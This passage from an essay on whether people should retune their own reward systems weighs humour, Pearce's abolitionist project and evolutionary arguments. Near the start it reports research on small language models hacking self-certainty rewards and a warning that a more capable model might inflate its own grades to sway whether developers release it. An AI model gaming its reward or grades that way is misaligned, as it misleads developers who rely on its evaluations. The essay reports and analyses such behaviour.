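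Nearly all the language models above had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Most of the tasks were grid worlds, short maths problems or small programming exercises, and the researchers usually handed over control of the reward deliberately. Larger models may not behave the same way, but it isn't clear that they would do better. Joarder et al. found that a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for self-certainty collapsed completely by step 100. He et al. found that models that were more often right when they were confident lasted longer before collapsing.

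Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might also inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it. Taking the grade out of the reward would not remove that incentive.

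## Should one retune a reward system one does not fully understand?

When one of Metoyer's agents failed, Metoyer could train another with a larger penalty for resets. A person who retunes their own reward system can't start again with a new brain, and has to judge the change using the brain they changed. We also don't fully understand that system, and nobody knows for certain what purpose humour serves. But many people benefit from naltrexone without understanding everything the brain's opioids do, so incomplete understanding alone isn't enough reason to rule out retuning.

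### A better setting, but in which direction?

The commenter who doubted in 2013 that anyone's level of humour is optimal reasoned that things in general are unlikely to be at their best level unless something has strongly optimised them. Someone replied that this was close to an argument that would fit anything. It does apply to almost any trait, and it supports becoming more easily amused as much as it supports becoming less so.

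Suppose a person's present level of amusement is 100, and usefulness (by their considered aims) falls with the square of the distance from the best level. The best level is d points away, and the person moves s points. The gain is

right direction: d² − (d − s)² = 2ds − s²

wrong direction: d² − (d + s)² = −2ds − s²

If both directions are equally likely, the average is −s². A step in a random direction therefore does harm on average, however far the person is from the best level. If p is the probability of choosing the right direction, the average gain is

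2ds(2p − 1) − s²

This is positive only when s is less than 2d(2p − 1). If the best level is 20 points away and the person is 70% sure that it is lower, any cut of more than 16 points does harm on average, and the best cut is 8. The commenter with the rubber band reported a cut of 50 to 80. If the best level were 60 points lower, a cut that large would help a great deal, but one would need good evidence of both the direction and the distance.

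The commenter who made the optimality argument accepted that it didn't justify fine-tuning humour. Justifying fine-tuning would require comparing its benefits and drawbacks with those of whatever else one could be doing.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Natural selection has also been acting on human brains for a very long time, so it has probably optimised humour strongly, although for fitness rather than for anyone's considered aims. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this into a test for proposed improvements to human beings, the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They mainly had drugs and genes in mind, but *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* applies the test to mental techniques, which are closer to using a rubber band.

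One possible answer is that the trade-offs have changed, as they have for the craving for sugar. Attention is another example, since our ancestors had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while an office worker has to ignore distractions. For humour, one could argue that people would do better with less amusement, because comedy is now available all day and paperwork needs long concentration. But many people now live alone or deal mostly with strangers, which could make a talent for laughing with others more valuable than before. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), an updated version of the chapter, specifies that the best trade-off must have moved in a "determinable direction". That direction is clear for sugar but not for humour. The chapter is also cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy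 and nobody fully understands what. Humour is similar, because nobody fully understands everything it does either.

A second answer is that people want different things from what selection favours, as with contraception. To use this answer, one has to name the effect that would have reduced fitness and be willing to accept it. If no such effect comes to mind, there may be a hidden one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Less humour would probably mean fewer friends and allies. A hermit might accept that, but most people want friends for their own sake, so in this case they largely want what selection favours.

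The remaining explanation is that evolution couldn't have made the change. Some changes are impossible for it, such as building a skeleton out of titanium. Others are blocked because the steps in between are harmful, as may have happened with the appendix. Losing the organ entirely might have been an advantage, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection works against shrinking it. Neither obstacle seems to apply to humour. People already differ in how easily they laugh, and if that difference is partly inherited, selection could have lowered the average gradually.

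Evolution can also be too slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, and one that raises fitness by 10% takes about 2,300 years. Office work is far too recent for selection to have adjusted humour to it. This explains why no adjustment has happened, but it doesn't show whether the adjustment should be up or down.

A more promising idea is that people can know things about their own situation that no inherited rule could account for. Organ recipients take drugs to suppress their immune systems, which helps them but would harm almost anyone else. Similarly, someone might want to stop laughing at a funeral or while checking the dose of a medicine. But that is a reason to control amusement at particular moments, not to lower it permanently.

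So the challenge doesn't clearly support reducing humour. When the possible explanations conflict, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest weighing their probabilities, gathering more information or giving up the idea. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the test assumes evolution optimises better than it does. Bostrom and colleagues reply that if so, the test merely raises too many false alarms, and a change that passes it deserves more confidence. This is a good reply, but a false alarm can lead someone to reject a real improvement. Experience should therefore be able to overrule the test, as they accept, so a drug with good results in trials doesn't need an evolutionary explanation before anyone may take it.

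### Parts that evolved together

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, gave another reason for caution. He argued that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others, so it works properly only if they behave roughly as they always have. His example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that their frontal lobes are of normal size but the back of the cortex is smaller, so signals from the front have too much influence. If he is right, changing the balance between healthy parts of the brain is enough to change a personality.

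Yudkowsky also argues that each change to the brain is riskier than the last, because it takes the brain further from the conditions its parts evolved for. Something like this happened to the bookkeeper, who cut the reward for comedy and then turned to the phone, which was even less useful than comedy. Nobody would know what cutting the reward for the phone would lead to until they tried it.

One reader objected that people with Williams syndrome may be good at talking because they practise it so much. Others pointed out that biological systems often tolerate disturbances well, that people can recover abilities after brain damage, and that surgeons can transplant a kidney even though kidneys didn't evolve to be moved. So the argument doesn't show that every edit will fail, but it does favour changes within the range of ordinary human variation, where other people already live with similar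 settings. Being somewhat less amused than average is within that range, but losing four fifths of one's amusement may not be.

### When the edit changes the judge

An edit can also change how the person judges it. Suppose the bookkeeper's edit frees time worth 4 a week and removes laughter worth 7. Before the edit, the bookkeeper would count that as a loss of 3. Afterwards, the bookkeeper cares less about laughter and counts its loss as only 2, so the same edit looks like a gain of 2. If asked, the bookkeeper will say the edit worked, even if it was a mistake.

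Yudkowsky warned that people might not notice if their goals shifted a little at a time. One reader answered that this happens to everybody, and that people are usually pleased with their new goals. Another replied that someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either. Both are right, so being pleased with a change afterwards is weak evidence that the change was good.

Most former smokers wanted to stop before they did, and the benefits to their health and finances also suggest that stopping was a good idea, so the same doubt seems to apply less to their gladness at having lost the desire. Someone who had lost all empathy might be equally content, but would have been horrified by the prospect beforehand. Approval both before and after a change is therefore better evidence that the change was good than approval at only one of those times, although a person can be wrong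 both times.

It also helps to ask people who have lived with both settings. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. In an online discussion of Jo Cameron, a woman who feels almost no pain, one reader said they had been unusually happy until biological problems and their mother's death. They wanted their old disposition back and expected to be a better person with it. They made this judgement when they were less happy, so induced contentment can't explain it, though people may remember happier times too fondly.

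When someone retunes their own reward system, people close to them may notice changes that they miss. One of Yudkowsky's readers took an antidepressant that greatly improved their mood and energy but also drew them into pointless arguments. The reader doubted they would have noticed this had they been less introspective, but the people they argued with presumably noticed.

If an agent uses its current reward function to evaluate every proposed edit to that function, it can prevent an edit from influencing its own evaluation. But the formal results show that the agent will then protect any mistakes in the current function.

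### Redesigning pleasure on purpose

Some people want much larger changes. The British philosopher David Pearce hopes to use genetic engineering to end suffering in all sentient life. Pearce told Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that if people's experiences now run from −10 to +10, their descendants' could run from +70 to +100. They would still have good and bad days, and would use the differences to decide what to seek and what to avoid. This differs from wireheading in the usual sense, where pleasure stays the same whatever a person does.

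The mathematics of reward gives this some support. One way to make the change is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling

An old −10 becomes 70 and an old +10 becomes 100. If these numbers were an agent's rewards and its life had a fixed length, every plan would gain the same constant, so the best plan would stay the best.

A learner with limited experience might behave differently, though. The agents in the box experiment explored more when hunger carried a small penalty. If an agent expects 0 from anything it hasn't tried, and everything it tries gives at least 70, it may stick with the first thing it tries. Its expectations would have to rise along with its rewards for it to keep exploring. Also, Pearce's numbers describe how life feels, which may not be the same as the signal the brain learns from.

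Bostrom and Sandberg think a higher baseline of happiness meets their challenge, because discontent helped our ancestors compete and people value happiness more than fitness. That seems right but incomplete, because discontent may also drive people towards things they value, such as finishing a book or leaving a bad job. Bostrom and Sandberg also admit that a trait may have evolved for more than one reason.

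Pearce's best evidence is that some people are already very happy and still function well. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation, feels almost no pain and reports very little anxiety. One of her hips became so worn that she needed a replacement, though it had never hurt. She has also burned herself and noticed only when she smelled it. Her case shows that a mind can work well with very little suffering, but also that pain can become too weak to warn of injury. We can't tell from one person how often that would be fatal.

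Pearce answers several common objections. One is that people need suffering in order to appreciate happiness. Pearce replies that nobody would tell a person in lifelong pain that they aren't really suffering because they have nothing to compare it with, and that if people do need contrast, they could have it between 70 and 100. Another objection is that happiness would make life meaningless, but Pearce points out that loss of meaning usually comes from severe depression. Pearce also argues that if we met a civilisation that had abolished suffering, few of us would urge it to bring suffering back. This last point is a good test for status quo bias, but it assumes the change has already worked, so it is little help in judging the risks of getting there.

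The analogy with reward hacking is harder to answer. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, argues that a machine's reward is a proxy for what its designer wants, whereas a person's pleasure is the person's own evaluation and has no outside designer. But pleasure and value can diverge even without a designer, because a person can enjoy something and still judge, on reflection, that it isn't worth doing. Pearce does recognise a real danger that an edit might increase liking and remove wanting, leaving people content but unmotivated. The essay cites GLP-1 drugs as proof that wanting can change while liking stays largely intact, but the trials described earlier don't establish that.

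*The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, an essay written with AI assistance, objects that Pearce merges the idea that people get used to good and bad events with the idea that genes fix the level of well-being they return to. Pearce needs that level to be hard to change by other means but easy to change by editing genes. Both can be true, as they are of eye colour, but the essay cites evidence against the first requirement. Robert Cummins found that each person's well-being varies within a range of about 18 to 20 points out of 100, and Bruce Headey found in long-running German surveys that people's goals, religious practices and activities can change their satisfaction for the long term. This evidence weakens the claim that only gene editing can help, though gene editing could still be effective.

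It is also unclear how easy the genetic changes would be. Pearce told Raal that changing a handful of genes could greatly reduce misery, but according to the 2026 essay, thousands of variants each affect well-being only slightly. Rare mutations like Cameron's might reconcile the two claims. Editing embryos would also make the problem of the altered judge as severe as possible, because the child would never have known another setting and would probably be glad of this one by design.

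Andrés Gómez Emilsson, another advocate of engineered happiness, proposed in 2016 to avoid the traps of wireheading with a different design. Gómez Emilsson distinguishes fast euphoria, as from exercise or stimulants, slow euphoria, as from a massage or opioids, and spiritual euphoria, as from meditation or philosophy. There are three traps:

- Drugs provoke the body into resisting them, so their effect fades and withdrawal follows.
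- A single kind of euphoria can take over a person's life. The fast kind is especially risky because it also reinforces whatever the person happens to be doing at the time.
- People who lose interest in everything else will lose out to competitors who care only about surviving and multiplying.

The proposed solution is to make each kind of pleasure temporarily reduce a person's response to more of it and make another kind easier to reach. Gómez Emilsson imagines a couple who work with great enthusiasm in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon and relax deeply at night. They never want to stay in one state for long.

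This would probably prevent a person from pressing one button all day, but the bookkeeper could still cycle between comedy, music and hot baths without doing any paperwork. Gómez Emilsson recognizes that such people would need to remain useful to others, and suggests that they could sell their discoveries about new states of mind. Whether they stayed useful would then depend on finding buyers, since nothing in the design of the reward would ensure it. The scheme also requires more control over the brain than anyone has.

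### What would the humour edit be worth?

Suppose the bookkeeper can halve their amusement permanently. These invented assumptions measure everything in hours of good work per week:

- There is a 50% chance that the bookkeeper will spend less time looking for amusement, which frees 4 hours. Otherwise the edit frees none, because liking can fall without wanting.
- The lost enjoyment is worth 1 hour.
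- There is a probability P that friendships suffer. They are worth 40 hours, and would lose a fifth of their value, or 8 hours.

expected gain = 0.5 × 4 − 1 − 8P = 1 − 8P

The edit is worthwhile only if P is below one in eight. Even if the bookkeeper were certain to save the time, the limit would rise only to three in eight, so the result would still depend on the effect on friendships. That effect is also the hardest thing to find out. The bookkeeper can count hours within a fortnight, but theories of humour differ on how much friendships depend on laughter.

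The result changes if the bookkeeper can try the edit and undo it. The table covers the case where a trial causes no loss and the bookkeeper keeps the edit only if the results so far justify it. In the middle column, the bookkeeper instead keeps the edit whenever it saves time.

| Chance that friendships suffer | Permanent edit | Trial that reveals only time saved | Trial that also reveals harm to friendships |
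|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.43 |
| 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 25% | −1 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 50% | −3 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

At 50%, an edit that would be a bad mistake if permanent becomes worth trying, provided the trial reveals the harm. Tracking only the hours would lead the bookkeeper to keep an edit whose harm to friendships outweighed the time it saved.

A simpler option is for the bookkeeper to watch comedy only at weekends. If that frees 3 hours and loses enjoyment worth 1, the gain is 2 with no risk to friendships, which is better than anything in the table. Retuning amusement itself makes sense only for someone who can't keep to such a limit, or whose problem is laughing in meetings rather than watching too much comedy.

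### Making a change less risky

A small change is less risky than a large one, as the first calculation showed, and it keeps the person within the range of ordinary human variation. But the change has to be large enough that people can distinguish its effect from a good week.

The change should also be reversible, and the person should check that it is. A drug usually wears off, but taking off a rubber band may not undo two months of learning. A trial period with a set date for deciding whether to continue makes the person less likely to stop just when the old desire is strongest.

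Finally, the person should judge the change by a measure that the edit can't affect. How satisfied they feel is a poor measure, because the edit may alter it directly. The number of accepted tax forms is better, but it leaves out friendship. The bookkeeper could wear the band under a sleeve in alternate fortnights and ask a friend, who doesn't know which fortnights are which, to rate the bookkeeper's company. This test wouldn't detect a friendship that took two years to cool. The two should agree beforehand on what would end the experiment, since the bookkeeper may later care less about the friend's answer.
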